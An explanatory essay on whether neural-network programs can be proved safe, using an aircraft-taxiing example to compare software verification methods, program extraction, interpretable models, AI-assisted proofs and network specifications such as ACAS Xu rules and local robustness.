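# Can a neural-network program be shown to be safe?

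## What a safety guarantee claims, and why trained networks resist the usual checks

A neural-network program gets its behaviour from numbers (its weights) found by a training procedure, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Such programs recognise images, transcribe speech and read medical scans, and engineers now put them in cars and aircraft, where a wrong answer can kill. Engineers have spent decades developing ways to check software before trusting it with that kind of job, but most of their methods assume that somebody wrote the program and can point to the part that does a particular thing.

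A guarantee that a program is safe means little unless it states what the program will be used for, which event must not happen, which situations are covered (the operating conditions) and what the evidence is. That evidence can be anything from a mathematical proof to a record of use in which the event has not occurred.

### An aircraft that follows a line

In this invented example, a neural network uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the line in all but at most one taxi run in a million. These figures are also invented, but the design copies a real research system, Boeing's TaxiNet.

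TaxiNet has two parts, a neural network and a handwritten controller. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, the network estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle by which its nose points away from it. The controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran an early version more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, in varied weather and daylight, starting the aircraft up to 8 metres off the centreline. Boeing wanted it to stay within 1.5 metres. It got that close within ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. The team then repeated failing runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate,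 and none of them failed again. The percentages don't predict how a finished product would perform, because they come from a prototype tested under deliberately broad conditions. The repeated runs are more informative because they show that the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the controller.

The handwritten half can be very short. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which treats the same taxiing problem, it is one line:

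φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the sideways offset, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. The further the aircraft drifts to one side, the more the wheel turns towards the other.

### How engineers check software that people wrote

Requirements tracing starts from a list of what the program must do. For each item, an engineer records the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise them. For example, the engineer would link the requirement "Steer back towards the line, harder the further off" to the formula above. The record shows which requirements have not been implemented and which code needs an explanation because it serves no requirement. In code review, a second person reads the code. A competent reader would notice if the first minus sign in the formula were a plus, an error that would send the aircraft off the taxiway.

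Coverage testing measures how much of the program the tests have run. Take a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b:

```
if a > b: return a
else:     return b
```

Two tests, one for each line, give full coverage. This is a useful minimum, since nobody should trust a line that has never run, but it doesn't show that the program is correct. If the programmer had typed `a > 5` by mistake, the tests (6, 1) and (2, 3) would still run both lines and return the right answers, 6 and 3, but (6, 7) would wrongly return 6. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) opens with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless for showing their absence.

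Static analysis establishes facts about a program from its text, without running it. It uses an approximate model of the program. *Technical Perspective* explains that this model accounts for every path a run could take. Engineers use static analysis mostly to rule out whole classes of errors, such as division by zero and reading outside the allotted memory.

Formal verification, the most thorough check, is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. The specification for the little program might require that, for any two numbers, the result is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If a > b, the program returns a, which is larger than b and equal to a. If a ≤ b, it returns b, which is at least as large as a and equal to b. Every pair of numbers falls under one of these cases, so the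 proof covers infinitely many inputs.

Larger proofs work in the same way. Vardi's *Program Verification* recounts how Tony Hoare and his predecessors attached to each point of a program a proposition that must hold whenever a run gets there ("a > b" just after the test succeeds) and reasoned from one point to the next. This used to take an enormous amount of work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that its developers had verified by 2009. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. The work required is now falling fast. According to *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), automated theorem proving improved so much in the summer of 2026 that a team can pay a company for a decent chance of a machine-made correctness proof, though not one that a person can follow.

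### What a neural network is

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple function to every result. The most common such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, a layer computes ReLU(Ax + b), where x is the list of inputs, A is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. The output of each layer becomes the input of the next.

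Bollig (2026) sets two tiny examples side by side in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. The first has three units in its middle layer:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b), h₃ = ReLU(−b); output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

A little algebra shows what it does. The last two terms always combine to give b, and the first adds a − b when a is the larger, so the network returns the larger of a and b, exactly as the two-line program does. The second network has the same shape and other weights:

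h₁ = ReLU(0.33a + 0.2b), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1a + 1.13b), h₃ = ReLU(1.03a − 1.03b); output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

It is much harder to tell what this network computes. Bollig reports that it turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79, which looks like a slightly noisy version of the same function. A tester might well stop there, but the pair (−5, −3) drives all three units to zero, and the network outputs 0.07 instead of a value near −3, the larger number.

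In a network of useful size, a training procedure rather than a person sets these weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* popularized the idea of treating the result as a program. On this view, the examples and the layout of the layers are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished program, the weights. Karpathy argues that for many tasks it is far easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write down how to produce it. Finding a painted line in a camera image, in rain and low sun, is one such task.

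### The same checks on a network

Tracing a behaviour to the part of the program responsible for it is the first check to fail. The taxiing network that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes has about 100 layers and more than two million weights, and no group of those weights is the part that handles wet tarmac. Repairs aren't confined to one part either. When a network gets a rare case wrong, Karpathy points out, its developers add more examples of that case and train again, which may shift any of the weights. A reviewer who read one weight per second without a break would finish in a little over three weeks and have learned almost nothing, because a weight has no meaning apart from the others. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes an older description of a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning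 to an observer".

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, is a poor check on a neural network. Ordinary code branches, so different inputs run different lines, but a typical network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single photograph therefore gives 100% coverage while testing almost none of the network's behaviour. The taxiing network above receives images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. The only branching is in the ReLU units, each of which either passes its number on or outputs zero, and every added unit can double the number of possible combinations.

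The difficulty with static analysis is that a neural network passes too easily. It uses a fixed amount of memory and takes the same number of steps each time it runs, and Karpathy lists among the advantages of such programs that they almost never enter an infinite loop. The classic checks therefore give quick, reassuring results, but they don't test whether the network locates the taxiway line correctly, so an aircraft can leave the taxiway without a run-time error.

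As Bollig writes, neural networks follow a precise sequence of instructions just as other programs do, and in principle they can be formally verified. Their weights define an explicit formula, so the common claim that nothing can be proved about them is overstated. The difficulty is that this formula is not readable as a description of what the network does. According to Logical Hacking, the techniques that industrial safety standards call for usually start from source code that describes the behaviour in human-readable form, which a network lacks.

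Bollig's second network shows as much. Restrict both inputs to the range from 0 to 10. The three units can then behave in only three ways, and in each the whole network shrinks to a plain formula:

- b at least as large as a: output = 0.9972b − 0.0048a + 0.07
- a larger than b, but b at least about 0.088a: output = 0.9943a − 0.0019b + 0.07
- b smaller than about 0.088a: output = 1.0783a − 0.9511b + 0.07

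Formulas of this kind have their largest errors at the corners of the region they cover, so it is enough to check the corners. The largest error is at (10, 0), where the network returns 10.853 instead of 10. The network's answer is therefore within 0.86 of the true maximum for every pair of numbers in the range. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, more than anyone could test, even though nobody can interpret the network's weights. Larger networks need automatic tools, and Galois, a formal-methods company, cautions that most techniques so far work only on relatively small networks.

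The proof required knowing, from outside the network, that the network's job was to find the larger number. A verifier always checks a statement of the form given in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025): for every input x that satisfies condition P, the output satisfies condition Q. For the taxiing network, P would have to define, pixel by pixel, which images show a centreline three metres to the left. Nobody can write that condition down. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write one for a similar task, telling dogs from cats, would probably not need a network. The lack of such a specification is usually a deeper obstacle than the size of the network.

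### What a proof about software is a proof of

Computer scientists disagreed about what a proof of a program establishes long before anyone tried to verify neural networks. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against program verification as a whole. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it, finding mistakes in it, simplifying it and using the theorem elsewhere, not because a formal deduction exists. They thought program proofs were so long, shallow and dull that nobody read them, so this process could not happen. They also argued that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somewhere there must be a step from one to the other that no proof can cover. A programmer who sees "VERIFIED" on the screen knows that the program matches its specification, but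 not within what limits the program will work or what it does beyond them.

The paper damaged the field. Funding shrank and students heard they should stay away, according to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). But the paper's main prediction has failed. De Millo and colleagues thought that fully automatic verification was impossible and that no real system would ever be verified. Vardi's answer to the social argument is that a modern proof assistant checks every step with a small logical core, so people need to scrutinise and trust only that core and can leave the 200,000 lines unread. An incomprehensible machine-made proof is acceptable if such a core has checked it. The logical point has held up far better, and it applies more strongly to a network, because the informal wish ("find the line") has no agreed formal version.

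The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. His paper *Program verification* distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and open to proof, from programs, which cause physical machines to do things. He argued that knowledge of what a physical machine will do comes from experience and is therefore uncertain, so no proof could guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, verification researchers accused Fetzer of inventing a goal for them and said they had never promised an absolute guarantee. Others replied that if the gap between a logic gate on paper and one in silicon ruled out useful proofs, it would rule out physics too.

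Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) explains how a proof can apply to a real machine. The proof concerns a mathematical model, and its conclusion holds of the machine to the extent that the model fits it. Evidence for the fit comes from experience, as it does for every other use of mathematics, including engineers' calculations about bridges. On this account, Fetzer was right that there is a gap between the proof and the machine, but wrong to think it fatal to verification. In a later exchange, Fetzer protested that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

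Experience with verified systems supports Barwise's view. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) asked one of the people who worked on seL4 what was left to test in a fully verified system. The list included code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it leaves out, timing, and whether the specification describes what users wanted. When researchers found bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, the bugs were in its unverified parts. So the proofs held for what they covered but did not rule out failures elsewhere.

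A safety proof for a neural network can leave more uncovered than a proof for most programs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a verifier often analyses a translated copy of the network in exact arithmetic, while the copy in use rounds its numbers. Proving that the aircraft keeps to the line also requires a model of its tyres and steering and, most importantly, a model of what the camera will see.

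### Four strengths of claim

Claims about a program's safety therefore vary in strength, and a reader judging one should first find out how strong it is.

| Strength of claim | Example for the taxiing aircraft | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for all inputs | Whatever the image, the steering command stays within the wheel's mechanical limits | The property is narrow: a permitted command can still steer off the taxiway |
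| Proved under stated assumptions | If the network's estimate of the offset never errs by more than a stated distance, the aircraft stays within 10 metres | The assumption may be false on a wet evening |
| Failure rate bounded with stated confidence | With 95% confidence, at most one taxi run in a million goes beyond 10 metres | Real runs may differ from the test runs |
| No failure seen so far | In 4,000 runs the aircraft never went beyond 10 metres | The true failure rate may be far above the limit |

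Even the first claim holds only if, as Fetzer pointed out, the hardware runs the program faithfully. The second also depends on premises about the world, so it is only as strong as the evidence for them. The third is statistical and needs a unit, because one failure in a million runs is a different rate from one in a million hours. The last describes only what has already happened. An aircraft that strayed once in 100,000 runs, ten times as often as the requirement allows, would still have about a 96% chance of completing 4,000 runs without a failure.

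The order ranks claims by how certain they are, not by how much they cover. The proof about the steering limits is beyond dispute but nearly useless to a passenger. A statistical bound on the chance of leaving the taxiway is less certain, but it addresses what the passenger cares about. People who sell systems sometimes let a narrow proof make a broad promise seem more certain than it is.

Engineers who accept all this still disagree about what to do with the network. Some would replace it with a program that people can read and check, even if it does the job less well. Karpathy expected many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't (the figures are illustrative), and the first can be the better choice for a safety engineer. Others would keep the network and bound its risk by proving what they can, testing the rest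 and adding simpler components to monitor it. A third group would keep networks out of critical roles altogether. MIRI quotes a 2009 statement that specialists in safety-related work distrust networks, however accurate they look on the available data, because no one can feasibly prove that they perform well on every possible input. Advances in verification have since weakened that objection to small networks with clear specifications. A network that reads camera images is neither small nor clearly specified, so the first thing to decide is whether the aircraft needs one.

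## Deciding whether the task needs a network when it runs

Engineers who say that only a neural network can do a job are usually claiming both that nobody could have found a solution without training a network on examples and that only a network can carry out the solution now that it exists. Suppose training had produced the first of Bollig's two small networks, which returns the larger of two numbers. Training would have discovered the method, but an engineer could then discard the network and ship the two-line program, which does the same job.

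The history of image recognition supports the claim about discovery. Programmers spent decades writing rules for recognising objects in photographs, and trained networks then did far better. But this shows only that people didn't manage to write an equally good ordinary program. One might still exist, and someone might be able to extract it from the trained network.

### Learning and execution

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that a neural network has no inherent advantage over ordinary code when it runs. Its advantage is in training. Because weights are continuous numbers, a training procedure can calculate how a tiny change in each one would alter the error, then adjust them all slightly to reduce it. Program text can't be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks the program. A search for the best Python program has to try separate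 candidates, and their number grows exponentially with the program's length. Once training is over, though, a network is just one way of doing a lot of arithmetic in parallel, and ordinary software can use the same chips. They write that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution," and expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with ordinary code that does the same thing.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the replacement to be proof-carrying code, which is software that supplies, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. They would also let an unreadable system propose actions if it attached a safety proof to each one. They see two ways to produce proof-carrying code. An AI system could write it directly, much as a physicist can write down how a ball falls even though nobody can read the physicist's brain. Or a second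 AI system could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks from the inside, to work out the algorithm from the trained network's weights and internal activity and express it as code. They admit that direct writing might come too late to help control such systems, because a system that could turn all its own unspoken knowledge into code might need to match human intelligence in general.

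The argument shows that networks aren't the only programs that can do the computation, but not that the replacement will be one a person can read or a prover can handle. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy verification. Extracting a program from the network helps if the mess lies in how the network stores its knowledge, but if the knowledge itself is messy, the extracted program will be messy too.

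### What researchers have extracted so far

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tests a method, MIPS, for extracting a Python program from a trained neural network. MIPS works on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The team trained these networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, including adding two binary numbers. For addition, the memory needs to hold only whether to carry a 1, and in a small trained network the memory values tend to bunch around a few separate points. MIPS finds these points, labels them with whole numbers, tabulates which label follows which, searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and turns that formula into a Python program.

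MIPS recovered a working program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, a language model used for comparison, wrote working programs for 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they covered 43. Language models write code much better now, so the comparison is out of date. The choice of tasks is a more lasting limitation, because all of them were algorithmic and would be expected to have short programs. The experiment tested whether a tool could find such a program in the weights, so it doesn't show whether one exists for reading a photograph.

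Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) worked on control, which is closer to the taxiing problem. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* they trained networks to play simple games and then trained a decision tree to imitate each network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. Their method, VIPER, lets the partly trained tree play and records the situations it gets into. It then retrains the tree on what the network would have done in those situations, with most emphasis on the ones where a wrong move would do the most harm. In three games the trees scored as well as the networks.

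One of these games was a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball in play. A tree with 31 nodes was enough to play it, and the researchers tried to prove that the tree would never lose. They defined a set of ball positions and velocities and used a verifier to check whether play that started anywhere in the set always returned to it. If it did, play could continue for ever. The verifier first found a starting position from which the tree lost, and the researchers had to fix this problem before they could complete the proof. Nobody would have attempted this proof on a network that played from screen images. However, the tree never had to process images. Even in the researchers' version of the Atari game, another program read the screen and supplied a short list of numbers describing the ball and the paddle.

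Direct writing has since produced code that runs in industry. For *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models propose changes to a program and kept the versions that scored best on an automatic test. One result was a formula of a few lines for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It compares the processor time and memory a job needs with what each machine has free. The team reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. They chose it over a trained network for the same task because it performed better and was easier to read, debug and predict. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted this outcome, and it occurred in a task that has a few named inputs and a simulator that can score any candidate.

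With language models, researchers have had to change the network before they could understand it. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a chosen task did not need. For the task of closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, this left a small circuit that detects the opening mark, records whether it was single or double, and copies the answer to the end. A person could do the same task with two lines of code. But forcing more weights to zero made the models less capable, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The taxiing network has only about two million, so its size alone doesn't rule out a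 similar approach. But finding a circuit for one narrow text task falls far short of fully explaining how a network interprets a wet taxiway.

So far, these projects have succeeded on short inputs with a plain meaning or on tasks narrow enough to isolate. None has turned a network that reads natural images into ordinary code that works equally well.

### Starting with a model that people can read

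Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would skip the extraction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that designers should train a readable model in the first place. Her best-known example concerns predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest if the person is

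- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Anyone can check such a model by hand and argue with it. (Whether a court should use it is another matter.)

Rudin also expects readable models to exist more generally, because when a set of data allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. Designers who never look for it wrongly conclude that a simple model would be less accurate. She also criticizes explanations added to an unreadable model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong on some inputs. This criticism does not apply to VIPER's trees, because they replace the network rather than explain it. A tree therefore has to play well but does not have to copy the network faithfully.

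Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something, whereas a single pixel in an image means almost nothing. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples and show which ones matched. A person can judge whether the matches make sense, but a trained network still determines what counts as a match.

### When the translation is as unreadable as the weights

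Any network can easily be turned into ordinary code by writing every weight as a constant and every multiplication as a line. The taxiing network would become a Python program of millions of lines, as opaque as the original. The existence of an equivalent program therefore doesn't show that the network can be replaced by code that is easier to understand. The main objection to Tegmark and Omohundro is that for perception and language, every equivalent program may be similarly long and opaque.

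The objection to translating a network into ordinary code is that the result may be no easier to review. To find a painted line in all weathers, a program has to combine many weak clues, such as a slight change of brightness, the direction of an edge, the texture of the tarmac and the place where the line was likely to be. How far to trust each clue depends on the others, since a bright streak means paint in dry weather but may mean a reflection in the rain. Language is also full of names, idioms and exceptions that follow no rule. If this information can't be expressed more briefly, any program that does the job must contain all of it, and translation would only move it from a table of numbers into a long list of if-statements.

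This can happen quickly with decision trees. A tree with 20 questions in a row can have over a million endings (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), which would make it unreadable. If each question concerns one number in the taxiing image, each answer still depends on at most 20 of the image's 216,000 numbers. Shifting the picture sideways by a few pixels may change all 20, although the line is still plainly there, so the tree would also be bad at its job.

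There are two partial replies. First, a long text can be checked if its parts stand alone, as the entries in a dictionary do. A long program made of separate parts, each with a stated purpose, would therefore be a real improvement on a table of weights. Second, unreadable code can sometimes be checked if someone can specify what it should do. In Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, the models were allowed to write assembly code of any complexity to make it faster. Nobody has to read the assembly because, for each algorithm and type of processor, a proof shows that the code computes what the specification requires and that its running time reveals no secrets.

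That works because cryptographers can define exactly what an encryption algorithm should output. Reading the taxiway image has no such specification, and even a perfect translation of the network would not supply one. Translation helps when the resulting program contains intermediate results that do have a specification. If one part outputs the pixels where the line's edges lie, the geometry that converts those pixels to metres can be proved correct, leaving only the search for the edges unproved.

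Whether extraction is worthwhile depends on the task, and an engineer can gather evidence about it. The most useful experiment is to extract programs of increasing size and plot how well each performs the task. If performance levels off near the network's at a few hundred lines, a short program can do what the network was doing. If every improvement requires another ten thousand lines, the objection probably holds for that task. The engineer should also test whether a reviewer can predict what a part of the program will do on new inputs, since a reviewer can find code readable without understanding it.

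Performance has to mean success at the task rather than agreement with the network. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 3,000 during a five-minute taxi run, so a translation that agrees with the network on 99.9% of images would still disagree with it about three times per run. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, and in others the translation may be right.

### Proofs of ordinary code have become cheap

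Moving work out of a network is more attractive if engineers can then prove the replacement correct, but until recently such proofs took too much effort for most projects. The 20 person-years that went into seL4 were typical. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore recently verified the borrow checker of the programming language Move, a component that rejects programs that could misuse memory. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the routine parts, and the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Language models suit the job because, as Kleppmann points out, any nonsense they invent does no harm, since the proof checker rejects it and they try again.

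The scale then grew quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had written security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

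The team took its specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude had to prove that the library met these specifications for every input, not just the ones tested. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program had to exit normally from each of 239 entry points on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer built in). OpenNET reports that the attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

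These results are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors to break into computers. But the property is narrow, since a library that decodes photographs could satisfy it and still return the wrong photograph every time. The proofs also assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most people run these libraries on other processors. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, and Leip (2026) starts from it in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team proved a property of complete runs of a program on the more common x86 design. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the processor is the specific model they worked with and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

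Stronger properties can be proved where a written standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm conforms to its published specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to produce about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code of the reference library for Signal, a messaging program. Among other things, the proofs establish that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes secure again after a theft. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

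None of these proofs concerns anything a network has learned, and the same seems to be true of the research institute RAND's work on the subject. Its June 2026 report, as summarised on Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. This is worth doing because an attacker who can alter the weights can defeat any argument about them. But verifying the software doesn't correct the network's own errors, such as misjudging a wet taxiway.

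Tegmark and Omohundro divide making proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the method, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Training had already made discovery easier, and generating and proving have become much easier too, so writing the specification now takes the most work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report the same from commercial practice, where the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but the published projects support their account.

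Sceptics doubt that easily produced proofs will spread from code to machines that move. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so examples should be easy to think of if it were remotely practical. In a reply to the post, Omohundro concedes that the slow uptake of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties, but expects AI systems with much greater mathematical ability to change this. The results of 2026 support Omohundro on software, but they don't answer the point about drones, because a drone's safety also depends on wind, sensors and other things that no one can fully specify.

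### Try the simpler program first

For someone deciding about a particular system, all this suggests an order of work:

1. Write the simplest program that might do the job, with an AI system's help if that is quicker, and consider whether a different sensor would make the job easier.
2. Run it and the network on the same test cases, including the rare and difficult ones, and measure how much worse it does.
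3. If the loss is acceptable, use the simpler program. If not, find out which part of the job causes it.
4. Keep a network for that part only, and have it pass its results to the rest of the system as a few quantities that people can measure independently.

The comparison has to use the accuracy the system actually needs. The difference between 99% and 99.9% may not matter for a film recommendation but may be decisive for an aircraft.

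In the taxiing example, the simplest program for reading the image would find pixels of the paint's colour, fit a straight line through them and use the camera's position to calculate the offset. An engineer could write it in a day, and it might work well on a dry morning. But suppose it loses the line on wet evenings, and one taxi run in a hundred takes place on such an evening. If each of those runs ends more than 10 metres from the centreline, the program fails ten thousand times as often as the requirement allows. Satellite positioning with a surveyed map might avoid the need for a camera, and the team should check that before going further. If the aircraft has to rely on its camera, it still needs a network to read the image.

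Steering doesn't need a network, because the one-line formula φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ is enough. The failures in Fremont and colleagues' simulations came from the network rather than this controller. Two more lines of code can limit any command to the wheel's mechanical range. It is then easy to prove that the command always stays within that range, and that an aircraft to one side of the line and pointing further away always gets a command to turn back. Training a single network to go straight from image to steering angle would make this easy problem part of a hard one.

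The formula also shows how the network's errors affect the steering command. With angles in degrees, an error of 1 metre in the offset and 5 degrees in the heading changes the command by at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 5 = 2.94 degrees. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) warn in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that systems assembled from separately designed modules often have no guarantee about their overall behaviour, because errors pass from one module to the next. That risk remains here, but the network passes only two numbers to the formula, and engineers can check both against a survey of the aircraft's true position.

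Correct steering code cannot make up for a wrong estimate. Suppose the network gets the heading right but always misjudges the offset by 11 metres in the same direction. The aircraft settles on a steady path along the taxiway only when the heading error and the steering command are both zero. By the formula, the estimated offset must then also be zero, so the aircraft is 11 metres from the real line. That is outside its 10-metre limit, even though the steering code has met its specification throughout.

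## Writing down what safe behaviour is

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) lists three things a verifier needs: a description of the system, a model of its surroundings, and a specification. The specification states exactly what the system must or must not do, so without it the verifier has nothing to prove.

The tasks that engineers give to networks usually lack a specification. As Bollig argued with the example of dogs and cats, anyone who could write one would probably not need a network. In a car's camera system, a formula for "pedestrian" would have to be true of a man pushing a bicycle and a child half hidden by a van, but false of a bus with a photograph of a person on its side. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that specifying by hand which inputs should get which answer is no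 easier than programming a solution.

Researchers therefore prove other properties instead, and anyone judging a safety claim needs to know which ones. The main ones follow, roughly in order of how much a proof about the network alone can establish.

### Rules about quantities that have names

Some networks receive a few measured quantities instead of an image. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers first stored the advice in a 2-gigabyte table, then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to replace it. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and both speeds. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the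 lowest score.

Engineers can write rules about such quantities directly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten, all of the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

where f is the network and P and Q are conditions on its input and output, as before. Three of the ten, in words:

- If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.
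- If the two aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn.

For the intruder directly ahead, P gives a range for each input, and Q requires some other advice to score lower than "clear of conflict".

Rules like these can be wrong too. One of the ten required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the team later concluded the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Another violation was a real error, in which a network's output for one input differed from the original table.

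Following the ten rules doesn't guarantee that aircraft will avoid collisions. The rules assume that the measured distances and speeds are correct, and *Reluplex* does not establish whether aircraft that follow the advice stay apart. ACAS Xu is also unusual because its networks compress a table of answers that engineers already had, while nobody has such a table for the taxiing network.

The usual file format for such rules, VNN-LIB, narrows the choice further. It allows a lower and an upper bound on each input, and simple comparisons between the outputs of one network. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, point out that it can't express rules that involve several networks or compare several runs. For example, a rule from Seshia and colleagues compares two runs by requiring that if one applicant gets a loan, an otherwise identical applicant who earns more should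 get it too. The CAISAR tool lets engineers write richer rules and translates them for existing verifiers.

### Small changes, same answer

For images, most verification work uses local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Alberti and colleagues give the formula:

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

Here x is one particular image, x′ is any altered version of it, and ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the difference, usually the largest change to any single pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, all the pixel values may change at once, each by up to 5% of the full range in either direction. The taxiing network outputs a distance rather than a label, so its rule would require the estimated offset to change by no more than a stated amount.

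Researchers like this formula because they can use it without defining a pedestrian or a painted line. It covers slight camera noise well, but not a shadow, a skid mark or a camera slip that shifts the image by one pixel, each of which can change some pixels by far more than ε.

The formula also doesn't require the answer to be right. A network that output "on the centreline, pointing straight ahead" for every image would be perfectly robust, but the aircraft would never steer. The usual fix is to start from an image whose correct answer is known and require that answer for every x′. This assumes that no change smaller than ε alters what the image shows.

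Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how badly that assumption can fail. They took a network that reads MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct answer. They then altered images within that limit, trying to make people see a different digit. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by a person, the latter no better than guessing. The proof was still valid, because the network kept its old answer, as guaranteed, for pictures that now showed something else.

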